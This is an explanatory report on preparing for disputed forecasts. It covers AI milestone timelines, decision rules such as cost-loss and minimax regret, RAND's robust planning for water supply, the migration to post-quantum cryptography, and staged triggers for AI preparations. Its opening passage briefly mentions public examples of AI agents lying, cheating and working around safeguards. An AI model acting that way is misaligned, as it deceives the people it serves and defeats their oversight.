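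Cotra still thinks that for AI these norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. Her colleagues at METR tried to repeat their early-2025 experiment on programmers, this time with newer AI tools, but it broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Cotra hopes that scientists will nonetheless agree in time to support serious technical standards. They can now test AI agents directly, and the public has seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

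Arrhenius's story shows that strict standards can delay a correct conclusion, but Cotra chose it knowing that he was right. It leaves out the speculations that proved false, which the standards exist to keep out of policy. Her warning also depends on the disputed dates. Suppose scientists need until the end of 2030 to agree. Expert A, from the three-expert example, thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive first, while Expert C puts it at 3%. Someone who finds C more convincing has little reason to think science is too slow. METR's broken experiment counts against Cotra's hope that agreement will keep up with AI, because AI progress made the study harder to run.

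Narayanan and Kapoor's position also has a weakness, because a government that refuses to use a probability still acts as if it had one. If the government rejects a preparation that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 50, it acts as if the chance of needing that preparation were below 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would place a heavy burden on particular people and companies. It is less convincing against training staff or buying equipment, and they accept that lower-stakes policies need less justification.

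Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor can't distrust all the estimates and still be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A product manager at Metaculus made a similar point in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, asking "what range?" the policies were supposed to suit. Anyone who chooses a range has already judged which probabilities are credible, though a range is easier to defend than a single number.

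The same reply defends probabilities for events without clear precedents. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" and 13 days before the invasion. This shows that such forecasts can be useful when evidence arrives every week, but it is much weaker support for forecasts of events decades away, where forecasters get little feedback.

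### When a range is enough

A planner does not need an exact probability if every credible value leads to the same decision. Under the cost-loss rule, this happens when all the credible values are on the same side of the threshold.

Adding another option to the three-expert example makes this clearer. The slow preparation costs $10 million, is ready at the end of 2030 and protects against a $50 million loss until the end of 2040. Suppose the planner can also buy a quick measure that costs $3 million, takes effect immediately and halves the loss until the end of 2040.

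The quick measure prevents a loss of 25 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2040, so it is worth buying if the chance of that is above 3/25, or 12%. A says 85%, B says 50% and C says 20%, so all three would buy it. Once the planner has the quick measure, the slow preparation can prevent only the other 25, and only if the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2040, which raises its threshold to 10/25, or 40%. A and B put the chance of arrival in that decade at 35% and C puts it at 17%, so none of them would add the slow preparation. The planner can therefore buy the quick measure alone without knowing which expert is right.

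Researchers at the RAND Corporation used this kind of reasoning before the US Congress renewed federal support for terrorism insurance. The central question in the renewal decision was whether the scheme would save or cost taxpayers money. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers ran a computer model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing losses of more than $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The scheme saved money over a very wide range of both. Two government agencies had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing, but almost any other assumption would have changed their answer.

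The credible probabilities often fall on both sides of the threshold, as the three experts' estimates did when the slow preparation was the only option. This is even more likely with estimates of extinction risk. A measure that cost 1% of the loss it would prevent would be justified at the median AI expert's estimate of 3% in the 2022 tournament, but not at the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Somebody also has to decide which values are credible. All three experts could be wrong in the same direction, and a fourth who put the probability for the decade at 45% would disagree with them about the slow preparation. The threshold is uncertain as well. If the slow preparation cost 8 instead of 10, its threshold would be 32%, and A and B would add it to the quick measure.

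### Choosing without probabilities

A planner who doesn't want to judge which probabilities are credible can use the minimax regret rule, which doesn't require any. The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the outcome that occurred. The planner works out the largest regret each choice could bring, then picks the choice for which this is smallest.

If the planner buys only the quick measure and the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2040, the total cost is $28 million, made up of $3 million for the measure and a $25 million loss. The best choice would have been the slow preparation alone, at a total of $10 million. The regret is the difference, $18 million. The table shows the total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. It leaves out losses after 2040, and the expected costs use the average of the three experts' forecasts.

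| Choice | Arrives by end of 2030 | Arrives 2031–2040 | Later or never | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 (22) | 50 (40) | 0 (0) | 40 | 25.8 |
| Slow preparation | 60 (32) | 10 (0) | 10 (10) | 32 | 21.3 |
| Quick measure | 28 (0) | 28 (18) | 3 (3) | 18 | 15.9 |
| Both | 38 (10) | 13 (3) | 13 (13) | 13 | 18.7 |

The best choice under minimax regret is to buy both the quick measure and the slow preparation, but the quick measure alone has the lowest expected cost, at about 16 against 19 for both. Adding the slow preparation saves 15 if the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2040, and wastes 10 otherwise. The averaged forecast gives a 29% chance of the saving, worth about 4.4, and a 71% chance of the waste, which costs 7.1, so adding the slow preparation loses nearly 3 on average.

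A planner who follows minimax regret ignores the 29% and the 71%. The largest regret is 18 for the quick measure alone and 13 for buying both, so the planner buys both, however unlikely the milestone is to arrive in the 2030s. None of the three experts would do this, because buying both is cheaper on average than the quick measure alone only for someone who gives the milestone more than a 40% chance of arriving in that decade. Buying both could still make sense as insurance for a planner who suspects that all three experts are wrong about the 2030s.

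The planner's choice under minimax regret can also depend on an option the planner rejects. Suppose an emergency measure costs 5 and prevents the whole loss, but only until the end of 2030. It needs the same staff as the other measures, so the planner can't combine it with them. Choosing it could bring a regret of 45, so the planner rejects it. But if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, the best possible cost is now 5 instead of 28, which adds 23 to the regret of every other choice. The largest regret becomes 33 for buying both original measures and 23 for buying the quick measure alone. The planner now buys only the quick measure, although its cost and effects haven't changed.

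Extreme outcomes can also dominate the decision. With the original options, the planner would add the slow preparation if it cost less than 12.5. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome, in which the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2040 and causes a loss of 500. The slow preparation would prevent that loss, and the quick measure would halve it. The planner would then pay up to 125 for the slow preparation, even if that outcome had a one-in-a-million chance. In an expected-cost calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance would add only 0.25 to the slow preparation's value.

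Unreliable probabilities can also mislead a comparison of expected losses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives. Any probability above zero then makes preventing extinction everyone's top priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

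### Robust decision making

Planners usually predict the future and then look for the best plan for it. Lempert and colleagues warn that this can cause gridlock, when people argue about the prediction instead of the plan, or overconfidence, when they choose a plan that fails if the prediction is wrong. They prefer robust decision making, which starts from a plan. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, find which conditions make it fail, and revise it until it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. In the 2025 chapter *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert still argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive.

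The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used the method to re-examine its 2005 plan. The agency intended to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water, but had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures with different assumptions about climate, water imports and the agency's ability to carry it out. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% more than it had expected.

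The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures, mostly when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change also reduced imports more than expected. RAND then tested a version in which the agency would take the same first steps, compare supply with demand every five years, and add further measures if the gap grew too wide. That version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose this approach with some extra recycling and water storage at the start, which reduced the failures to 25. Taking every measure at once would have prevented almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

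These results come from a model, so they don't show how well the agency's water supply has fared since. According to Lempert and colleagues, the work helped the agency agree on a plan with its customers, including some who doubted climate change. People could accept the plan without first agreeing on a forecast, which may be the method's main attraction for planners facing a dispute about when AI milestones will arrive.

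But the analysts' choice of futures affects the results. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) explains that rainfall declines in all 200 futures. According to the climate projections, a decline was more likely, but an increase of about 10% was also possible, and the original plan performed well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The 120 failures therefore don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. If RAND had added 200 wetter futures in which the plan succeeded, the same plan would have failed in 30% of all the futures.

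Sampling possible futures evenly still involves assumptions about them. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of the Colorado River Basin, warns that analysts who vary each factor evenly and independently may misrepresent a river system in which the factors affect each other. That could change which policies look most robust. Similarly, a planner who simulates an AI milestone arriving early as often as late, then counts how often a plan fails, is treating the two as equally likely.

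The answer also depends on the highest total cost the planner will accept. In the three-expert example, if that limit is 30, the quick measure alone stays within it in all three outcomes, while buying both exceeds it if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030. If the limit is 20, buying both stays within it in two outcomes and the quick measure alone in only one. Neither result uses the experts' probabilities, but changing the limit reverses the decision.

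### Measures for any timeline

Some people think planners should spend far less time on dates. One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that a measure is probably too fragile to pursue if every small change in the forecasts affects the case for it. On this view, the danger has been close enough for years to justify a pause, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The campaigner also complains that people give up promising projects because those projects might not have their full effect until 2029, then lose months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse.

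The complaint about abandoned projects is fair. Suppose a project would bring equal benefits every year from 2027 to 2036, but only until the milestone arrives. Expert A's median date is the end of 2030, so someone who planned only up to that date would count four years of benefits. But A gives a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive later. If A's probability is spread evenly within each period, the project would bring about 5.4 years of benefits on average.

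One could reply to the campaigner that although people do plan too much around the median, narrowing the range of dates would still help. Evidence-based forecasts have also brought AI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise have focused on other problems.

Timing also changes which measure is best. If the planner in the example knew the milestone would arrive by the end of 2030, the quick measure alone would be best. If the planner knew it would arrive in the following decade, the slow preparation alone would cost 18 less. If the planner knew it would arrive after 2040, neither would be worth buying.

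The case for a pause also depends on when dangerous systems will arrive. If they are decades away, governments would have to maintain the pause for decades or risk lifting it before it mattered, and the losses from it would grow every year. Even a measure that works for any arrival date may not suit every view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they would oppose a pause even if everyone agreed on the timing.

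The quick measure is justified under all three experts' forecasts largely because it is cheap. If it cost 6 instead of 3, its threshold would be 24%, and C's forecast would no longer justify it.

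## How has the world prepared for quantum code-breaking?

For about ten years, governments and companies have been preparing for a quantum computer that could break the encryption behind websites, payments and software updates. Nobody has built such a machine, and experts disagree by decades about when anyone will. These preparations are a real example of spending money on a disputed forecast.

### What the machine would break

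Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It also lets people sign messages and software so that others can check who issued them. One common method, RSA, is secure because ordinary computers can't find the factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve methods use shorter keys and rely on the difficulty of a related problem. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could use to solve both problems.

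Spies can already copy encrypted data and store it until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data that would still be sensitive then. Digital signatures don't face the same early threat, because nobody can forge a software update today with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

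Researchers have developed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that resist all known quantum attacks. Switching to them is difficult because organisations have to find every place they use the old methods, and often have to wait for suppliers to update their products.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-founded the security company evolutionQ, gave planners a simple test of whether they have left the change too late. As Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, explain, an organisation may be unable to protect its data if

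years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until the machine exists.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for five years and needs five years to switch its systems to new encryption. A record sent just before the switch is complete must stay secret until ten years from now. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in eight years, spies who copied records sent in the last two years of the switch could read them while they are still sensitive. If it arrives in 13 years, the hospital has three years to spare.

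*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by Mosca and Piani, summarises a survey of experts, who on average gave a 28–49% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years and a 51–70% chance within 15. These figures imply a median date roughly 13 years away. A hospital that needs the machine to be more than ten years away would conclude from the median alone that it was safe, but it would have a 28–49% chance of being too late.

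Planners can also use a forecast distribution to estimate how much risk each year of delay adds. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years. A message that spies copy today has a 28–49% chance of becoming readable in that time. For a message sent with the old encryption five years from now, the chance is 51–70%. Migrating before then can protect the later message, but not the one spies have already copied.

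These percentages assume that someone copies the message and later thinks it worth decrypting. The inequality also leaves out the cost of migrating and the harm from a leak, so a planner still needs something like the cost-loss rule to decide how much to spend.

### The expert surveys

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has published a survey with evolutionQ every year since 2019. Respondents estimate how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours, within periods from five to 30 years. This milestone is defined far more precisely than general AI.

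Experts choose one of seven ranges, from below 1% to above 99%. The middle range runs from 30% to 70%. In the table, the lower figure in each pair assumes every expert meant the bottom of the chosen range, and the higher figure assumes the top.

| Survey | Experts | Average chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | up to 11% | up to 31% | |
| 2024 | 32 | up to 14% | 19–34% | at least 39% |
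| 2025 | 26 | | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The gap between 28% and 49% therefore comes from the width of the answer ranges. Individual experts' estimates differ much more than that. According to the Global Risk Institute's full *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, 15 of the 32 experts put the chance within ten years below 5%, while five put it above 70%. Those five account for about two-thirds of the 19% average, so, as in the three-expert example, the average probability of early arrival depends mostly on the few people who think it likely.

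Mosca and Piani say the experts' timeline has accelerated. The lower ten-year average rose by nine percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but part of that rise was to be expected because the ten-year window ended a year later in the 2025 survey. In the 2024 survey, the lower average was about four points higher for each extra year between ten and 15 years ahead. If nobody had changed their mind, the 2025 figure would have been about 23%, so only about five of the nine points suggest a change of view.

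The sample is also small. If three of the 26 experts moved from the 5–30% range to the middle range, the averages would rise by three to five percentage points. Marin Ivezic (2026), a security consultant, makes the same criticism in a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, and notes that none of the respondents was based in China. He adds that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the 2025 survey, so experts have not moved steadily towards earlier dates. The company that runs the survey also works in quantum security and benefits when customers worry about the threat, though the respondents include independent academics such as Shor.

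Even a single forecast can be misread. *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Bashiri and Bernstein, 2025) is a public mailing-list discussion of a German government study, held after a reader had misunderstood the study's "conservative" estimate. Bashiri, who co-wrote the study, explained that the team expected code-breaking quantum computers within 16 years "with high probability". To an engineer, a conservative estimate allows plenty of time to get the machine working, but to a security planner, it assumes the machine will work early.

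### How many qubits an attack needs

Researchers can also calculate how large the machine would have to be. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit.

Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) estimated that an attack on RSA would need 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware. In March 2026, Google researchers published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), which gave an estimate for attacking the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. The same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic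 qubits* (2026) gave much lower figures for machines that use single atoms as qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2048-bit | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA, 2048-bit | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | elliptic curve, 256-bit | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible* | elliptic curve, 256-bit | 26,000 | a few days |

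Only the first two rows show progress on the same problem with the same kind of machine. The third estimate is for an easier target, although Babbush and colleagues say it is nearly 20 times lower than earlier estimates for that target. The fourth depends on a different kind of hardware.

All four numbers are far beyond existing machines. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to cryptocurrencies, puts the best machines of 2026 at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Google's estimate would require roughly 450 times as many, with no more than about one error per thousand operations. *Brace for impact* (2025) reported that nobody had yet run the whole elliptic-curve attack on a curve of the relevant type. It proposed a series of test problems, from 6 bits up to the full 256, to make progress easier to follow.

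These calculations don't give a date for the attack, because the date also depends on how fast the hardware grows. Gidney's twentyfold cut in the qubits required saves a little over four doublings in the number of usable qubits. That would bring the attack forward by about four years if the number doubled every year, or by nearly nine if it doubled every two years. Gidney sees no way to cut the qubits required by another factor of ten unless the hardware assumptions change.

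The experts in the 2025 survey answered before the March 2026 estimates appeared, so their probabilities may be out of date. Forecasters may also have less published information to use in future. Babbush and colleagues kept the details of their attack secret and published a mathematical proof that they have it, and they think other researchers should stop publishing such details too.

### Deadlines

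The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new algorithms in 2016 and approved the first three in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. That November, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) set out NIST's draft schedule for retiring the old methods. NIST would "deprecate" them after 2030, meaning users could keep using them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the final version, published on 27 October 2026, has the same dates.

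Some organisations have to move sooner. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* describes a June 2026 executive order that set earlier deadlines for the US government's most sensitive systems. Google announced its own date in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*. The Canadian and European dates below come from Ivezic's review.

| Who | What they must finish | By |
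|---|---|---|
| Google | its own migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, most sensitive systems | new methods of agreeing on keys | end of 2030 |
| US agencies, most sensitive systems | new signatures | end of 2031 |
| EU operators of critical infrastructure | migration | end of 2030 |
| Canadian federal departments | high-priority systems | end of 2031 |
| US agencies, all systems | migration | 2035 |

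Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows such dates in 24 jurisdictions and says regulators keep setting earlier ones.

Google's announcement gives 2029 only as its deadline for finishing the migration. National Law Review treats that deadline as a forecast, writing that Google says a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive as early as 2029. The internet company Cloudflare reasonably infers that Google is worried about such a machine arriving by 2030, because Google has started to prioritize digital signatures, which are safe until the machine exists.

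The deadlines are demanding. NIST says earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the approval of a standard to its full use, and at that pace this one would finish between 2034 and 2044. Yet the deadlines may still be too late. Based on the 2025 survey's averages, an ordinary US government system that migrates at the end of 2035 has a 28–49% chance of doing so after a code-breaking quantum computer arrives.

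### How much has changed

An October 2026 review by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping, while post-quantum signatures lagged behind (summarised in Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Babbush and colleagues report that post-quantum methods already protect some internet traffic.

This order makes sense, because spies can collect encrypted data now but can't yet forge signatures. Signatures are also harder to replace. Slides by NIST's Andrew Regenscheid (2026) show that one of the new signatures is 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common RSA signature. Larger signatures slow down some systems and don't fit into others.

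Cryptocurrencies depend on signatures and are further behind. *Quantum Horizon* found that none of the 20 largest was fully post-quantum, although a few smaller ones were designed to be. Some coins may never be safe. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, often because their owners have lost the keys needed to move them to safer addresses.

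Surveys of companies are less reliable, since the organisations that run them often sell security products or represent firms that do. The Trusted Computing Group's *91% of businesses do not have a roadmap in place* implies that 9% have one. *Entrust's 2026 Report*, from Quantum Zeitgeist, cites a survey conducted for the security company Entrust in which 38% of organisations said they were preparing. Both figures could be right, because "preparing" can mean as little as holding a few meetings, but neither measures how many systems have changed.

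### What prompted people to act

The earliest work did not depend on a forecast date. Cloudflare started on post-quantum cryptography in 2017, two years before the first Global Risk Institute survey. One of its technology chiefs told Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, that the company saw the code-breaking machine as "a foregone conclusion". It was enough for Cloudflare to believe that the machine would come and that changing the internet's encryption would take a long time. Hudson, who heads the OpenSSL Corporation, similarly argues in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that businesses should ask how long their own migration would take, since nobody can tell them when the machine will arrive.

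New estimates of how hard an attack would be have changed some target dates. Google attributed its 2029 target to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of how many qubits an attack needs. The American executive order followed three months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that Google's work prompted it. The 2035 target for the whole US government, set in 2022, has not changed, even though the estimated number of qubits needed to attack RSA has since fallen twentyfold.

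The surveys seem to have mattered more for persuading people to spend money. HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* cites the 2025 survey when describing the bank's own migration programme. Other companies are still waiting. A security chief at Volkswagen and Audi in South America told ITPro (*Post-quantum cryptography is now top of mind for cybersecurity leaders*) that it is hard to justify investing in "something we can't yet see", and that the first public attack will create urgency. Migrating then would not protect data that spies had already copied.

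Official deadlines give everyone a date to work towards, which matters because a company can't finish migrating until its suppliers have. Programmers fixing the year-2000 problem already had a date, because software that stored years as two digits could fail on 1 January 2000. This is one reason that episode is a poor guide to quantum computing. The digital-rights group EFF also calls the comparison imperfect.

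### The case for waiting

Some experts think people exaggerate how close the threat is. An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC calls a code-breaking machine in the 2020s extremely unlikely, because published results are far from what an attack requires. One respondent to the 2024 survey put the chance at almost zero within ten years and exactly zero within five, but added that progress could speed up suddenly. Another would not go above 50% for any period, since researchers might discover an obstacle they can't overcome. Migrating too early also has drawbacks, because new methods can be slower and a rushed change can create security holes.

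The argument for waiting is strong for signatures but much weaker for secrets. If an organisation is confident that no machine will exist before 2045 and needs ten years to replace its signatures, it could wait until 2035 to start. But if it sends a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2051, even a machine that arrives in 2045 could expose it.

Gidney does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he agrees with retiring the old methods between 2030 and 2035 because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". His reasoning is consistent with the cost-loss rule.

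### How preparing for AI differs

People who prepare for quantum code-breaking know what to do. Cryptographers have tested the new algorithms for years. Someone could still find a flaw in them, but an organisation can reduce that risk by using old and new methods together. It can also tell when it has finished by listing every system that uses the old methods and checking that each one has changed.

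With advanced AI, people disagree about the remedy, including whether a pause in development would help, and about what would count as success. A government could carry out its AI plan on time and still not know whether it had made the country safer. Governments may therefore spend money on finding a remedy before they spend money on deploying one, as happened in cryptography, where NIST issued its first standards eight years after its call for algorithms.

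Partial preparation is also easier to value in cryptography. The slow preparation in the three-expert example does nothing until it is finished, but a bank that has changed half its systems when the quantum computer arrives has already protected much of its data. Hudson points out that even the first step, finding out where an organisation uses cryptography, would help it respond to ordinary security flaws if the quantum computer never arrived. Some AI preparations, such as better defences against hacking, may also be useful before they are finished, but half of an international agreement to limit AI might achieve very little.

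Preparing for quantum code-breaking may even delay it. Klaus Mølmer, a physicist who answered the 2024 survey, expects governments and investors to have much less reason to pay for a code-breaking machine once post-quantum cryptography is in use worldwide. He expects researchers will then build quantum computers suited to other work. By contrast, companies build advanced AI mainly because it is useful, so better defences against its dangers would give them little reason to stop.

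## What should be prepared now, and what should wait for a signal?

A government doesn't have to start every proposed preparation for advanced AI at once. Training people to test AI systems is fairly cheap and takes years, so a government that waits for a clear sign of danger may start too late. A legal limit on AI development could cost a great deal every year, so imposing it decades early would be a mistake.

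### Sorting the preparations

When to start a preparation depends on how long it takes, what it costs, whether a government can reverse it, and how useful it will be if the milestone comes late. The table applies these criteria to seven common proposals. Its entries are rough judgments because governments have little experience with such preparations for AI. Model weights are the numbers a company obtains by training a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

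| Preparation | Lead time | Cost | Reversible? | Use if the milestone comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | about a year | low | easily | high, because records build up |
| Emergency plans | months | low | easily | moderate, with regular updates |
| Trained evaluators | several years | moderate | yes, staff can move to other work | high, if their skills keep up |
| Security of model weights | months for basic steps, years for protection against foreign spies | moderate to very high | the money is gone | high against ordinary theft |
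| Legal powers | one to several years | low until used | slowly | high, if the law fits later designs |
| New research fields | about ten years | moderate | mostly | very high |
| Binding limits on development | years, if several countries must agree | very high | companies can't recover the lost time | low if they begin decades early |

Incident reporting, emergency plans and evaluator training are cheap enough to start now under almost any forecast. A research field takes so long to build that one started only after a signal would be ready too late.

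Evaluators can do little without access to the models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Anthropic had not shared its Claude Mythos 5.1 model with testing bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A government can pass a law now that lets it demand access, and decide later when to use that power.

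Governments can treat binding limits the same way, by developing the means to enforce them before deciding whether to impose them. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, instead proposes an immediate slowdown, starting with voluntary pledges, to allow time to build ways of detecting secret AI development, testing dangerous abilities and monitoring incidents. Binding rules would follow. The slowdown would require a greater sacrifice than building the tools first, but it would also help if the tools would otherwise come too late.

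### Planning for both early and late arrival

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range, because that would mean assuming the others are very unlikely to be right. Many forecasters known for early dates also have wide distributions.

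Ord expects ministers who hear about this uncertainty to make two mistakes. One is to choose whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which he thinks is very unlikely to happen before the events themselves.

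He recommends hedging against early arrival by putting more resources into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, although he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on.

Projects that take five years or more could be very valuable if AI arrives late. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity and now has more than 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival. But his examples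 are all successes, and a test of his guess would also have to count the slow projects that failed.

One reader of the essay agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people should still focus on AI arriving early. The reader argued that early arrival is easier to plan for, because the world will have changed less, and more dangerous, so work on it can achieve more. The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to be fairly useful even if AI comes late, and generally to do little harm, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

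They also disagree about dates. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within five years, while Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time. Part of this gap may be because the forecasts are about different events, since AI could fully automate AI research before it transforms the rest of the world.

### What would settle the disagreement

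Suppose a funder has to choose between a fast project and a slow one that would be worthless if AI arrived within five years. Let e be the chance of arrival in that time. The fast project is worth a if AI arrives early and b if it arrives late, and the slow project is worth v if AI arrives late. The slow project is the better choice if

v × (1 − e) > a × e + b × (1 − e), or equivalently v > a × e / (1 − e) + b.

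The next table sets a at 1 and shows how valuable the slow project would have to be.

| Value the fast project keeps if AI arrives late | Value needed if early arrival has a 20% chance | Value needed if early arrival has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 |
| half | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| all | 1.25 | 2 |

How well the fast project transfers matters at least as much as the disagreement about dates. Going from no transfer to full transfer raises the bar for the slow project by 1, while going from Ord's probability to the reader's raises it by 0.75. Transfer is also easier to study. Researchers could look at projects that people started around 2016 because they expected AI soon, and check how many are still useful.

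One of Ord's examples suggests that preparing for early arrival can do harm if AI comes late. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which helps it keep its lead if AI arrives soon. If AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build a better chip industry. Ord writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but focused on shorter timelines. Another reader complained that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. If a fast project would do harm in the long run, b is negative, and a slow project doesn't need to be worth as much to beat it.

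A large funder can pay for both kinds of project. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on early or late arrival adds a fixed amount of value, and a doubling is k times as valuable for early arrival. With no transfer, the best share to spend on early arrival is

k × e / (k × e + 1 − e).

With Ord's 20% and k equal to 1, the share is 20%. If k is 3, because the world would be less prepared for early arrival, the share rises to 43%. Ord recommends this kind of hedging. With the reader's 50% and k equal to 3, the share is 75%, which leaves a quarter of the money for late arrival.

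### Staged commitments

Governments can also spread their preparations over time through a staged commitment. They start immediately on whatever takes longest and name in advance the observable events, or triggers, that will start each further stage. The Californian water agency's revised plan, with its checks every five years, worked this way.

Whether to rely on a trigger depends on how much preparation costs. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving and would cause a $100 million loss that preparation could prevent. If the milestone isn't coming, the trigger still has a 10% chance of going off. Assume the government spends nothing when the trigger comes too late to help.

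| Cost of the preparation | Expected expense of starting now | How often the trigger must give enough warning for waiting to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | in at least 48% of arrivals |
| $4 million | $4 million | in at least 91% of arrivals |

For the expensive preparation, waiting for a trigger saves money on average, even if the trigger fails half the time. The cheap preparation should start now unless the trigger is very reliable. Since an emergency plan is cheap, there is little reason to delay it, even if a suitable trigger exists.

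### How much warning is enough?

A trigger is useful only if it precedes the milestone by more than the action's lead time. That lead time has to include the months officials need to confirm the trigger and approve the money.

Suppose a government wants to protect model weights better before AI systems can complete 160-hour software tasks, about a month's work, 80% of the time. Confirming that AI has reached the trigger takes two months, approving the money takes four, and the security work takes 18, so the government needs 24 months' warning. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times in that time. The trigger therefore has to be 2.5-hour tasks (160 / 2⁶), completed at the same 80% success rate.

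A trigger of eight hours, a full working day, would come nearly seven months too late. It is 4.3 doublings away from 160 hours, which gives about 17 months' warning. The horizon had reached 3.1 hours by spring 2026, so a government with the 2.5-hour trigger would have started by then.

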